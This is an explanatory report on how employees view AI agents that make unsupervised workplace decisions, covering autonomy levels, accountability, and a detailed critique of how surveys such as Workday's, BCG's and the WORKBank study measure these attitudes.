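# What employees think of AI agents that make decisions at work: oversight and accountability

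## What it means for an AI agent to decide at work

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting in other systems, with limited human direction. In a company, the goal might be to answer a customer's complaint, fill next week's rota or recover money from a supplier. The agent works in the same systems as employees, such as email, the accounts ledger and the personnel database. Some of its steps are decisions, and these can be unsupervised, meaning that they take effect without a person approving them first. Researchers, consultancies and software vendors have begun to ask employees how they regard such decisions, what oversight they want and who should be accountable for mistakes. Employees' answers depend a good deal on what they think an agent is and what kind of decision they have in mind.

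*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agent products, treats words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, with no claim about intentions. This report uses "decide" in the same way, to mean that an agent's output determines what happens next.

### Agents, chatbots and fixed rules

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) review how researchers evaluate these systems and report that no standard definition of an agent exists. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model's control over its own process and its use of tools. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that plans, carries out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interacts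 with its environment "with little to no human oversight". A system that stops for a signature before every payment would hardly meet that definition. A definition that requires only that human direction be limited would include such a system, and it should, because employers can choose how much oversight to apply to the same software.

An AI agent is a general-purpose AI model that developers have given access to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "scaffolding" for these tools and the code that joins them to the model. A user typically states a goal in ordinary language, and the system then plans, acts and keeps track of details.

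Suppose a company has paid for 500 valves at $50 each but received only 460, so the supplier owes it a refund of $2,000. A chatbot can explain the contract to the purchasing clerk and draft a letter of claim, but she has to send it. An agent can send the letter, read the reply and post the refund to the ledger. Staufer and colleagues classify a system as an agent if it works with little oversight, breaks a high-level goal into smaller ones, changes things in its environment, and copes with vague instructions across related tasks. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions, and for permission to write to a computer as well as read from it. Because an agent can act on its own, its errors can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's errors usually do harm when a person acts on them.

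Fixed-rule automation also acts without anyone's approval at the time. The company's accounts software may already contain a rule that issues a claim whenever the invoice lists more goods than the delivery note. The person who wrote the rule made that decision in advance. But the supplier might reply with an offer of $1,500 to close the dispute, which the rule doesn't cover. Lassiter and Bent describe an old version of this contrast in computer science, between "reactive" systems, which follow condition-action rules, and "deliberative" ones, which hold an internal picture of their surroundings and reason from it. A purely reactive system can act only in situations that its designers considered beforehand.

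However, computer scientists have called both kinds agents, so the boundary is partly a convention. Commercial products blur it further, because many business platforms let a company define a fixed sequence of steps and place an agent inside one of them. A worker at the end of that sequence may be unable to tell whether a rule or a model produced the result.

### One refund at five degrees of autonomy

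Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the better-known levels of driving automation as a later example. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels for agents, each named after the user's remaining role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another piece of software. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request for economic research, but the clerk's refund would illustrate them equally well.

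When the clerk is the operator, she runs the claim and the agent helps when asked. She finds the shortfall, plans what to do about it and writes to the supplier. The agent compares the invoice with the delivery note or suggests wording, but sends nothing unless she tells it to. The $1,500 offer arrives in her inbox and she answers it.

As a collaborator, she shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. The agent searches past deliveries for similar shortfalls while she phones the supplier, whom she knows. She can see all of the agent's progress and take over any part of its work at any time.

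When the user becomes a consultant, the agent plans and runs the claim over a longer stretch and asks the clerk for knowledge and preferences it lacks, such as whether the company wants to keep this supplier's goodwill and whether it would rather have cash or credit. She can pause the agent and request changes, but she may not be able to take over the claim or rewrite the agent's letters herself.

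The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue without her, because it has failed, needs a password or has reached an action that requires her consent. As an approver, the clerk specifies before the agent starts that she must sign off on any settlement below the full amount. The agent writes to the supplier, receives the offer of $1,500 and asks her to accept or reject it. If the supplier had paid the full $2,000, the agent would not have contacted her.

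At the highest level, the clerk is an observer. The agent detects the shortfall, makes the claim, accepts $1,500 and posts it to the ledger. The clerk can read the activity log, but her only control is an emergency switch that shuts the agent off, and using it will not recover the missing $500.

Every decision at the observer level is unsupervised, and so are some at lower levels. An approver sees only the decisions covered by her list of approvals. If the clerk had not anticipated that the supplier might offer 40 valves next quarter instead of money, the agent might accept the offer without asking her. Feng and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem in approver-level design, because an agent cannot always tell reliably which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Even a collaborator leaves the agent to finish its own share of the tasks. The level therefore describes the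 general arrangement, but a particular decision is unsupervised if no person approved that step.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. An agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, however capable it is, while a simple agent that runs calculations all day in the background has high autonomy. So a company could make its refund agent more autonomous without improving the underlying model, by removing the approval step and leaving only a log.

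They concede that at the observer level the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Vendors nonetheless sell agents that can work this way. Of the 30 products in their index, Staufer and colleagues classed 13 as business workflow platforms. People configure these agents closely at the design stage, but once deployed the agents often run between the consultant and observer levels. An incoming email or a database change can trigger them, and for six products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, the index records no human involvement while the task runs. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval of actions by default, but a customer can let automatically triggered agents work in the background without it. Four of the 30 products had no documented way for a user to stop them. The researchers relied on public documents as of the end of 2025 and a few developers'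 corrections and did not test the products, so their findings show what companies can buy but not how they configure it.

### Decisions an employee hands over, and decisions about the employee

In every version of the refund example, the clerk is the agent's user and hands it part of her own work. This is a delegated decision, meaning a decision within an employee's own work that the employee hands to an agent.

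Suppose the company installs another system, which distributes refund cases among the clerks, times them and reports the slowest to a supervisor. This system makes decisions about workers, meaning any decisions by an AI system that assign, rate, hire, pay or dismiss the person concerned. The clerk did not request any of this. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user is her employer, and someone else controls the off-switch, if there is one. This practice is usually called algorithmic management, which the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines as the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. The definition covers both simple scheduling programs and agents.

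Survey designers often merge the two situations. A person asked about AI "making decisions at work" could think of either the refund or the supervisor's report, and might reasonably give opposite answers for the two. The same software can also do both jobs. The clerk's refund agent keeps an activity log so that she can check its work, but her employer could use the log just as well to track how often she overrules the agent.

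Some decisions belong in neither category. In many banks, an automated system approves or refuses a customer's loan and an employee passes on the result. The decision concerns the customer, and the bank, not the employee, handed it to the software. The employee still has to deal with the customer, so it helps to distinguish the power to make a decision from the duty to answer for it.

### Authority and accountability

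Decision authority is the power to determine what is done, and accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. In most offices, people expect the same person to hold both, or at least people close to each other in the hierarchy, but an AI system can separate the two.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems in their daily work and sorted the systems by where authority and accountability lay. Clinical software was an "assistant" because it flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, while the doctor made the decision and was accountable for it. Loan-approval software was an "arbiter" because it issued the decision and bank staff had to justify it to customers. Scheduling, hiring and resource-allocation systems were "managers" because their output became the expected course of action. Lee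 and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where a worker is accountable for an outcome that an AI system wholly or partly decided.

The clerk's refund shows how the mismatch can arise without anyone intending it. The agent, operating at the observer level, gave up $500 of the company's money. When an auditor queries the shortfall months later, the clerk must explain a concession she never made, because her name is on the supplier's account. The agent's level of autonomy does not determine who is held responsible. The company could equally hold the manager who installed the agent responsible, or the vendor if the contract allows it.

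Formal approval does not guarantee real authority. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that the system's recommendation had become the starting point, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team. A person still formally approved each choice, but much of the power to decide had moved to the software.

Sixteen interviews can show that such arrangements exist, but not how common they are. Some of the systems were rule-based. Lee and colleagues counted a system as having agency if its output had a consequential role in someone's work, regardless of how autonomous an engineer would consider it. That definition is defensible for a study of workers' experience, but it means that findings about "agentic" AI at work are sometimes based on software that would fail the four criteria in the agent index.

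### How common agents are

Most figures on agents specifically come from firms with something to sell. The consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 11,749 workers in 14 markets for its 2026 *AI at Work* report, and 30% said that agents were already integrated into workflows, up from 13% in 2025. Surveys of organisations produce higher figures, because an organisation can answer yes if just one team is trying agents. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025 and found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the figure, warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. About half of the European organisations that the Top Employers Institute surveyed were using agentic AI in some form by April 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Research Reveals SA Organisations Must Redesign Work; Not Just Adopt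 AI*. The institute certifies employers, and organisations that seek a certificate are unlikely to be typical.

Public bodies have less of a stake in the answer, but their headline figures cover AI of every kind. In August 2026, 44% of employed respondents to the European Central Bank's consumer survey used AI at work at least weekly and around 18% used it daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. In OECD countries, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, as did 52% of those with 250 or more, WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026) reports. These figures are a rough upper limit on the use of agents in the populations they cover, because they also include people who ask a chatbot to tidy up an email.

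### Attitudes, beliefs and behaviour

Figures of this kind describe behaviour, or people's own reports of it. An attitude is an evaluation, such as whether someone approves of an agent settling refunds, would accept its verdict on their own performance, or thinks a person ought to sign first. The Human Agency Scale, which Lee and colleagues describe as a five-level rubric of preferred human involvement in a task, records attitudes in this sense. Beliefs about what agents can do are separate from attitudes. In BCG's survey, 61% of respondents believed that agents could do at least half their job within three years, but this forecast does not show whether they would welcome the change. It is also hard to know what they were forecasting, because 52% of respondents had only a limited understanding of what agents are.

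The clerk could hold any combination of these. She might believe the agent would get a better settlement than she does, object to it accepting one without her, and use it every day because her manager told her to.

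## How these attitudes are measured, and where the measures mislead

A researcher has to ask the clerk which combination she holds, and her answer will depend partly on the form of the question. Vendors and consultancies usually ask people how comfortable they would be with something, or have them pick their main concerns from a list. Psychologists prefer scales, which combine the answers to several statements into one score. Other researchers describe an invented case and vary its details, or interview a small number of people at length. Many news reports about agents at work are based on two commercial surveys from 2025, one by the software company Workday and one by BCG, which are easy to misread for different reasons.

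### Comfort ratings and the Workday survey

In a comfort rating, people read a short description of something an agent might do and say how comfortable they would be with it. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, money and AI agents, published its comfort ratings in an August 2025 press release, *Research Reveals 75% of Employees Are Ready to Work with AI* (2025). The release omits one result, on financial decisions, which Workday's blog post *The Secret to AI Optimism and Adoption Is Setting Boundaries* gives as 40% and CFO Brew's *Finance professionals see AI agents as a potential solution* (2025) gives as 41%.

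| What the agent does | Share comfortable |
|---|---|
| Works alongside the respondent and recommends new skills | 75% |
| Makes financial decisions, such as allocating a department's budget | 40% or 41% |
| Manages the respondent | 30% |
| Operates in the background without human knowledge | 24% |

*You're Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, reports that besides agents that recommend skills, respondents were most comfortable with agents that helped them complete tasks and agents that worked with one another.

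The word "employees" in Workday's headline is misleading. Hanover Research, which carried out the survey in May and June 2025, questioned 2,950 "full-time decision-makers and software implementation leaders": 706 in North America, 1,031 in the Asia-Pacific region and 1,213 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. These people choose business software or put it into service. Most of them presumably have a boss, so it makes sense to ask whether they would mind being managed by an agent, but they have far more say in the matter than a purchasing clerk does. Workday's blog post calls the same people "leaders" in one paragraph and "employees" in another. The human resources magazine HCAMag headlined its story *Majority of workers not OK being managed by AI agents*, while UNLEASH (2025), a news site for the same profession, correctly wrote that 75% of leaders were comfortable with agents as teammates.

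Who is surveyed can greatly affect the results. Workday reports that 82% of organisations were expanding their use of agents. In BCG's survey, published two months earlier, 13% of respondents said their company had integrated agents into its workflows, and 56% said it was experimenting with them or running them under human supervision. The other 31% said their company had not deployed any or that they did not know. The questions differ, but part of the gap surely arises because Workday surveyed people who implement software, who are more likely to work at organisations that are adopting agents.

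The results also depend on which answers count as "comfortable". According to CFO Brew, the 41% figure for financial decisions covers people who were "very" or "extremely" comfortable. Workday probably counted the other roles in the same way, since its release describes the 75% as "highly comfortable". If so, the 70% not counted as comfortable with an agent as manager include people with milder reservations. For example, if 30 of 100 respondents were very or extremely comfortable, 35 moderately, 20 slightly and 15 not at all, a journalist could truthfully write either that only 30% are comfortable being managed by an agent or that only 15% reject the idea outright. Workday's release does not give the full distribution, so readers cannot tell which description is fairer. Computer Weekly's *Workday research* reverses the figure, reporting that 30% of respondents were "discomfited" at the prospect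 of an agent as manager.

The wording of the 24% figure has changed the most from the original. Workday describes agents operating "in the background without human knowledge". ASIS International presents the figure as comfort with AI that works "without direct human oversight", and HCAMag says "without their knowledge". In a single sentence of its own blog post, Workday applies the 24% to both "making critical decisions" and working in the background.

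These are different situations. If the clerk's agent accepts the $1,500 without asking anyone and she reads about it in the activity log that afternoon, the decision is unsupervised but not secret. If the agent worked without human knowledge, she would have no log to read and might not know that the company had an agent. In HCAMag's version, her manager might know about the agent while she did not. A person could accept the first situation and object to the other two, so the 24% probably understates comfort with unsupervised decisions that people can see afterwards, though it is impossible to say by how much.

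Answers about trust can also be misread as answers about oversight. CFO Brew reports that 45% of finance professionals trusted people more than agents with compliance, risk management and governance, while 25% trusted agents more and the remaining 30% favoured neither. HCAMag describes the result as "a strong preference for human oversight", but the question compared people with agents for the same work and did not ask whether one should check the other. Someone who trusts the agent more might still want a colleague to sign off on its results.

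Workday also claims that exposure to agents "drives" trust. Its evidence is that 36% of respondents whose organisations were only exploring agents trusted their organisation to use them responsibly, compared with 95% of those further along. But these were different people at different companies, each surveyed once. Companies where managers already trust the technology are likely to adopt it faster, and a manager responsible for a large rollout has a reason to speak well of it. To show that experience raises trust, Workday would have had to survey the same people before and after they used agents.

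### Lists of concerns and the BCG question

BCG's *AI at Work* (2025) covers 10,635 workers in 11 markets and charts their top three concerns about AI agents. Decisions made without human oversight came first at 46%. Unclear accountability when something goes wrong was at 35%, and bias or unfair treatment was at 32%.

In BCG's survey, 46% of workers cited unsupervised decisions as a concern, but BCG does not state beside the chart how many concerns it listed or how many a person could choose. The other 54% can be counted as unworried only if BCG asked about each concern separately. If respondents chose a few concerns from a longer list, some of that 54% may also worry about unsupervised decisions but have chosen other concerns.

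When a survey requires everyone to choose the same number of concerns from a list, the shares can be used to rank the concerns against one another, but not to measure how worried people are overall. Suppose 1,000 people must each choose exactly three concerns from a list of ten. They make 3,000 choices, or 300 per concern on average, so the average share is 30% whether everyone is badly frightened of agents or barely interested. In general, if everyone chooses k items from a list of m, the average share is k/m.

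Under these rules, 46% would be about one and a half times the average share, making oversight a clear leader, while 32% for bias would be barely above average. The 54% who did not choose oversight might include many people for whom it was the fourth-biggest concern. If respondents could instead tick as many concerns as they liked, 46% would be closer to the share who were worried about oversight. CIO Dive, a trade news site, described the three items as employees' "top three worries", which is a safer summary than any statement about how many people are worried.

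BCG's numbers limit what the rules could have been. If everyone chose exactly three options, the shares must add up to 300%. The top three add up to 113%, which leaves 187% for the rest. Each of those can be at most 32%, or it would have made the top three. Five more options could add at most 160%, so there must have been at least six more, for a total of at least nine. The list may have had ten options, but it could also have been longer, or the rules looser.

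BCG does give the rules for another question in the same survey, which asked people to pick their top two of seven feelings about AI's effect on their work. The average share for a feeling is therefore two-sevenths, or about 29%. In 2025, 28% picked concern, close to that average. BCG compares this with 40% in 2018 and concludes that concern is fading. But the share who picked confidence rose from 17% to 36% over the same period, and because each person had only two picks, the combined share for the other feelings had to fall. A worker who was just as concerned in 2025 as in 2018 would not be counted in the 28% if confidence and curiosity had become their top two feelings.

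The Asia-Pacific edition of BCG's *AI at Work* (2025), published that October, combines the Japanese and Indian respondents from the global survey with 2,516 people surveyed in July in seven other countries. Decisions without human oversight again come first with 46%, and the other two shares in the top three are again 35% and 32%. But concern that agents may be misaligned with the organisation's values replaces accountability in the top three. Opinion in the region may differ and the percentages match by coincidence, or someone may have mislabelled a bar in one of the two charts. Until BCG publishes the full list, the second place in this ranking is less certain than the first.

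### Why 35% in 2025 and 47% in 2026 do not make a trend

In BCG's 2026 survey, 47% of respondents ranked "AI-driven accountability" among their top three concerns, while 35% chose unclear accountability a year earlier. The 12-point difference does not necessarily mean that concern about accountability rose.

BCG's 2025 and 2026 questions differ too much to compare directly. In 2025 people responded to a specific complaint about agents, that responsibility is unclear when mistakes happen. In 2026 BCG asked about accountability in general over the next two to three years, so a person content with present arrangements could still choose it. The other answer options may also have changed, and if BCG removed a popular one, the rest would gain in the ranking. BCG also added Australia, the Nordic countries and the Benelux to the markets it surveyed.

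The change in who answered could matter even more. The 2025 figure covers all 10,635 respondents, while the 2026 figure covers only the 8,849 who had heard of agents and used AI regularly, about 75% of that year's 11,749. The share for the whole 2026 sample would be 35%, the same as in 2025, if none of the excluded quarter would have ranked accountability in their top three, and 60% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is so wide that readers can conclude little about change from the two figures.

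### Attitude scales

One odd word can distort the answers to a single question, so psychologists try to ask people how much they agree with several statements about the same thing and average the answers. The most detailed scale for AI in the workplace is probably the one in *Attitudes towards artificial intelligence at work* (Park and colleagues, 2024), developed using three samples with 2,841 people in total. It has 25 statements in six groups. Three groups cover how useful AI seems (its quality, its adaptability and its value to the respondent personally). The other three cover anxiety about using AI, job insecurity and how humanlike people think AI is.

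*Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Organizational Contexts* (2025), a study of Italian workers, reproduces some of the statements. "AI produces correct information" falls under perceived quality, "Using AI would give me greater control over my work" under personal utility, "Using AI for work is somewhat intimidating to me" under anxiety, and "AI has desires" under humanlikeness.

Researchers usually use Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, to test whether such statements belong together. In its standardised form, alpha equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Four statements with an average correlation of 0.5 produce an alpha of 0.80, but so do twelve with an average correlation of 0.25, so a long scale can look consistent even if its statements are loosely related. Researchers commonly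 treat 0.70 as the minimum. In the Italian study, alpha for the six groups of statements ranged from 0.77 for humanlikeness to 0.90 for adaptability and job insecurity.

A high alpha means only that people answer the statements in a similar way. The statements may still leave out what a reader wants to know, and none of the six groups includes a statement about who should have the final say. The purchasing clerk could consider AI accurate, feel no anxiety about it, expect to keep her job and still insist on signing every settlement herself. Her score would be highly favourable, but an employer would be wrong to take it as consent to unsupervised refunds.

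Scales from research on technology acceptance, which studies why people adopt new tools, have the same gap. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025) adapts an established acceptance questionnaire to AI at work. Respondents rate statements such as "I find AI useful in my job" and "Learning to operate AI is easy for me", and others about whether senior management has promoted AI. These statements suit a study of whether staff will use a chatbot, but they reveal little about attitudes to an agent that acts on its own, which can affect the clerk's work even if she never operates it.

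*Look* (2025), which discusses how to study AI support in workplaces, points to a trust scale adapted for AI and keeps it separate from measures of acceptance and fear. Trust is more relevant to unsupervised decisions, but trusting an agent is not the same as consenting to let it decide alone. The clerk might trust the agent to find the best settlement and still want to approve it, because she will have to answer the auditor's questions.

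In *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) criticise older scales for neglecting moral concerns. Their four-item replacement measures attitudes to generative AI as a coworker, in roles from assistant to supervisor. They tested it on 296 students at Polish universities, with an average age of 21. Students with more favourable attitudes were less anxious about interacting with AI, less troubled by humanlike features and less convinced that humans are unique. These links may well hold among employees too, but a student imagining an AI supervisor has less at stake than a warehouse worker who already has one. To measure the anxieties, the team adapted a scale about robots by replacing "robot" with "artificial intelligence". They had to drop a statement about feeling nervous while standing in front of a robot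 because it no longer made sense.

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Psychologists call this acquiescence and can counter it by mixing favourable and unfavourable statements. Suppose a respondent gives the maximum score, on a scale from 0 to 4, to six statements in praise of AI and six against it. After the researcher reverses the scores on the unfavourable statements, the respondent averages 2, which is neutral. With only the favourable statements, the same habit would produce an average of 4. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, start from a 12-statement scale that is balanced in this way. It has an alpha of about 0.90, and people who took it twice gave similar answers (a correlation of 0.80). Their shorter version has three statements each for work, healthcare and education, all favourable.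 They argue that the unfavourable statements did not measure a different attitude, so the scale loses little without them, and they report minimal response bias among 1,083 German respondents. The shorter scale suits large surveys, but it is more exposed to habitual agreement than the 12-statement scale.

Researchers disagree about which scales are reliable. Sikorski and colleagues say a widely used scale of general attitudes to AI has an alpha above 0.80, while Gnambs and colleagues cite the paper that introduced it as an example of poor reliability. It is safer to check the alpha in the study being read than to rely on a scale's reputation.

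### Experiments and interviews

Scales and comfort ratings leave people to imagine the details of a decision, while a vignette experiment supplies them. It can also isolate the effect of a single detail, which a comfort survey cannot. For example, a researcher might describe the clerk's refund to several hundred employees, telling a random half that the agent settled the claim alone and the other half that the clerk signed off first. The two groups are otherwise alike, so if average approval of the settlement is 4.5 out of 7 in the first group and 6.0 in the second, the clerk's sign-off accounts for the 1.5-point difference, apart from chance.

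A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Each participant might choose between two refund agents that differ in how much they can spend without permission, whether they keep a log and whether anyone can reverse their decisions. If participants pick agents with reversible decisions 62% of the time and the others 38%, reversibility raises an agent's chance of being chosen by 24 percentage points, averaged over the other features. Participants have to make trade-offs, whereas in a comfort survey they can ask for every safeguard. But the result applies only to the cases the researcher invented, so an effect found for a $2,000 refund may not hold for a decision to fire someone. If the participants are unlike the workforce, the average level of approval may also be wrong, even when the comparison between groups is sound.

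*The New Social Image* (2026) used videos of an AI system in a workplace to study how the AI's competence and its proactivity, or readiness to act unprompted, affected what people thought of themselves and their colleagues. After each video, participants rated the AI on both qualities and said how well they could imagine themselves in the situation. The ratings of the AI are a useful check, because a difference in proactivity that viewers do not notice is unlikely to explain their other answers.

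The participants also answered three questions about accountability (alpha = 0.80), defined as a "sense of duty and responsibility". An employer can hold a worker accountable whether or not she feels this. The clerk might feel no responsibility for a settlement that her agent made and still be reprimanded for it. When two studies disagree about whether agents reduce accountability, one may be measuring the feeling and the other whether workers are held accountable.

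Interviews are the best way to discover such differences because the interviewer can ask people what they mean. If a survey had asked the recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' study whether a person had the final say, it would probably have recorded a yes and missed the pressure to follow the software.

Interviews are much less useful for estimating how common a view is. Even a random sample of 16 people would have about a 19% chance (0.9^16) of including nobody who held a view shared by one worker in ten, and interviewers seldom choose people at random. It makes sense to interview people first and then write the survey questions in the terms they used. Vendors do not usually mention this step in their press releases.

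### Who answers, and how much they know

The least reliable figures come from polls that readers choose to answer. Suppose a newsletter invites its 10,000 readers to vote on whether they object to agents making decisions, and 20% of them do object. If 10% of the objectors respond and 2% of the others do, objectors cast 200 votes and everyone else casts 160, so the newsletter reports that 56% of its readers object. With ten times as many readers and the same response rates, the newsletter would report the same wrong figure from 3,600 votes, which would look more convincing.

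Academic studies can have milder forms of this problem. Sikorski and colleagues recruited students through emails, social media posts and a code displayed before lectures. The Italian study surveyed workers at organisations that were willing to take part. It received 356 completed questionnaires but tested its hypotheses only on the 154 workers who had already used AI at work. That was reasonable for a study of how AI affected their performance, but it left people who had avoided AI out of the main results. Gnambs and colleagues sampled more carefully, inviting 4,000 members of a German panel that had been recruited by random telephone calls. The 27% who answered differed from those invited by no more than five percentage points in sex, age and employment, but the team could not check whether people interested in AI were more likely to respond.

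Large commercial samples reduce random error, but their respondents can still be unrepresentative. If Workday had drawn its 2,950 respondents at random from the population it wanted to describe, the random error on its 24% figure would be only about 1.5 points either way. BCG's 2025 sample is broader, but it contains equal numbers of frontline employees, managers and leaders, and few companies have as many leaders as frontline employees. BCG found that 51% of frontline employees, 78% of managers and 85% of leaders regularly used generative AI, and it reported an overall figure of 72%. In a workforce that was 80% frontline employees, 15% managers and 5% leaders, the same answers would give 57%. BCG's chart of concerns about agents shows only the pooled result, so people outside the company can't adjust those figures for the mix of roles.

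Many respondents who answered the question about concerns also knew little about agents. Only 33% of BCG's respondents said they properly understood what agents were, yet the percentages for oversight, accountability and bias cover everyone. People will often answer a question about something unfamiliar if the options sound plausible, and most can see why a decision without human oversight might be worrying without knowing what an agent does. The description of the technology may make them more likely to choose that concern. BCG (2025), announcing the survey, called agents smart digital assistants capable of managing tasks independently, and its Asia-Pacific edition defined them as tools that act "with minimal human input". If respondents saw a definition like that, it had already suggested the leading concern to them. Workday's definition, quoted by Computer Weekly, also covers systems that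 act only "semi-autonomously within a defined scope", which sounds much less worrying.

BCG compared people by how well they understood agents. Of the 1,436 who could explain how agents work, 71% regarded them as a valuable tool for collaboration and 2% as a threat to some people's jobs. Of the 3,459 who had heard of agents but didn't understand them, 25% saw a valuable tool and 16% a threat. BCG concludes that fear fades as familiarity grows. That may be true, but enthusiasts are also more likely to learn how agents work. At least 59% of the less informed group chose neither description, which looks more like uncertainty than fear.

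Survey designers can reduce the problem by describing a concrete action, as a vignette does, or by letting people decline to answer. Gnambs and colleagues defined AI at the start and let respondents skip any statement they felt unable to judge. In 2026, BCG asked the accountability question only of AI users who had heard of agents. This also removes many uninformed answers, but it excludes the workers who know least about agents, who may still work under one.

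### What sponsors gain

Workday sells a platform for managing agents, and BCG advises companies on how to reorganise work around AI. These interests can influence the results without anyone falsifying a number, because a sponsor chooses the respondents, writes the questions and decides which answers go into the headline. In its title, Workday cited the 75% of respondents who were comfortable with agents as colleagues, and called them employees. BCG's report shows that companies that redesign their workflows get more from AI than those that only install it, and advises leaders to do the same redesign.

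The 24% figure serves Workday quite well, although it may seem especially trustworthy because a vendor has no obvious reason to publish an unflattering result. Workday argues in its blog post that clear boundaries make people more willing to adopt agents, and that technology providers should build those boundaries into their products. A customer who worries about agents operating unseen has a reason to buy software that keeps track of them.

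Academic researchers usually have less money at stake, and both Gnambs and Sikorski's teams declare no conflicts of interest. Still, anyone who introduces a new scale has some incentive to find fault with the old ones. The more useful difference is that academic papers tend to state how they recruited people and scored the answers, and some also publish the statements or the data. Gnambs and colleagues put their statements in an appendix and their analysis code online, so readers can check their conclusions. By contrast, readers cannot find out how many options the BCG question on concerns offered.

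## Handing one's own work to an agent

Some researchers ask workers about individual tasks they know from experience, because a general question about AI at work can't show which tasks each person would hand over. One purchasing clerk might gladly let an agent chase suppliers for refunds, while a colleague who enjoys haggling would rather keep doing it. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) collected task ratings from 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025. Their database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

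### The WORKBank study

The Stanford University team drew its tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. The team kept tasks that people can do on a computer and do more than once a month, such as analysing a borrower's finances or correcting payroll errors.

Participants first described their work aloud in a short recorded interview. They then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done. For each task, they said how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about their job if an AI could do it. The main question came next. It began "If an AI system can do this task for you completely", and participants rated how much they would want that from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely").

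For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above 3, which Shao and colleagues call a positive attitude to automation. Few tasks drew strong views, with 7.1% averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. Tax preparers most wanted to hand over scheduling appointments with clients (5.0), and payroll clerks were keen to hand over correcting past pay errors (4.6). But logistics analysts wanted to keep contacting potential vendors themselves (1.5), and editors wanted to keep writing (1.6). In the arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One art director was happy for AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

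Participants who answered 3 or higher could tick reasons for wanting the task automated. They chose freeing up time for more valuable work in 69.4% of these cases, the task being repetitive in 46.6%, automation improving their work in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%.

The survey offered no matching list to people who answered 1 or 2, so the reasons against automation come from the interviews. When asked how they imagined using AI, 28.0% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings. Shao and colleagues used a language model to sort these remarks into topics. Among the worried participants, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable (about 13% of all participants), 23.0% feared for their jobs (about 6%) and 16.3% thought AI lacked human qualities (about 5%). These shares of all participants are much lower than the 69.4%, but ticking an option on a list is much easier than raising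 a worry unprompted.

In another question, participants judged how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively" if an AI system were assisting them. The five possible answers form the Human Agency Scale.

| Level | Collaboration needed | What the level means |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None | The agent does the whole task alone |
| H2 | Limited | The agent works best with a little human input |
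| H3 | Moderate | Person and agent are equal partners and do better together than apart |
| H4 | Considerable | The agent can't complete the task successfully without human input |
| H5 | Essential | The agent can't function unless a person is continuously involved |

H3 was the dominant level in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation in which H5 was dominant.

### What the two questions measure

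For the automation question, workers were asked to imagine an AI that can do the task completely. A clerk who thinks today's agents get one settlement in five wrong could honestly answer "entirely" and still refuse to let one deal with her suppliers. The 46.1% therefore probably overstates what workers would have handed to the agents of early 2025. The question also leaves out the terms of the handover. The clerk might want the agent to do all the work but still expect to sign the settlement herself.

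Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration a task needs, but they describe the answers on the Human Agency Scale as the level of human involvement that workers desire. The two can differ. The clerk may resent correcting the agent's letters and still choose H4, because the letters need correcting. She may also think that an agent could settle the claim alone, which is H1, but want to do it herself because she likes the supplier. Participants who chose H3 or above could tick reasons for their choice. One of these expresses a wish, because it mentions "high-stake decisions which I would like to control", but most of the others are judgements about the task, for example that it requires specialist knowledge. So the popularity of H3 shows mainly that workers expected AI to need a fair amount of help from them, and is weaker evidence that they want an equal partnership.

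The 46.1% is also a share of tasks. Participants rated about four tasks each, so each task received only roughly seven ratings. Shao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, and divided the remaining variation in ratings into differences between tasks (0.066) and everything else (1.254). Differences between tasks therefore account for 0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254), or 5%, of the remaining variation, which means that two people's ratings of the same task have a correlation of only 0.05 after the adjustment.

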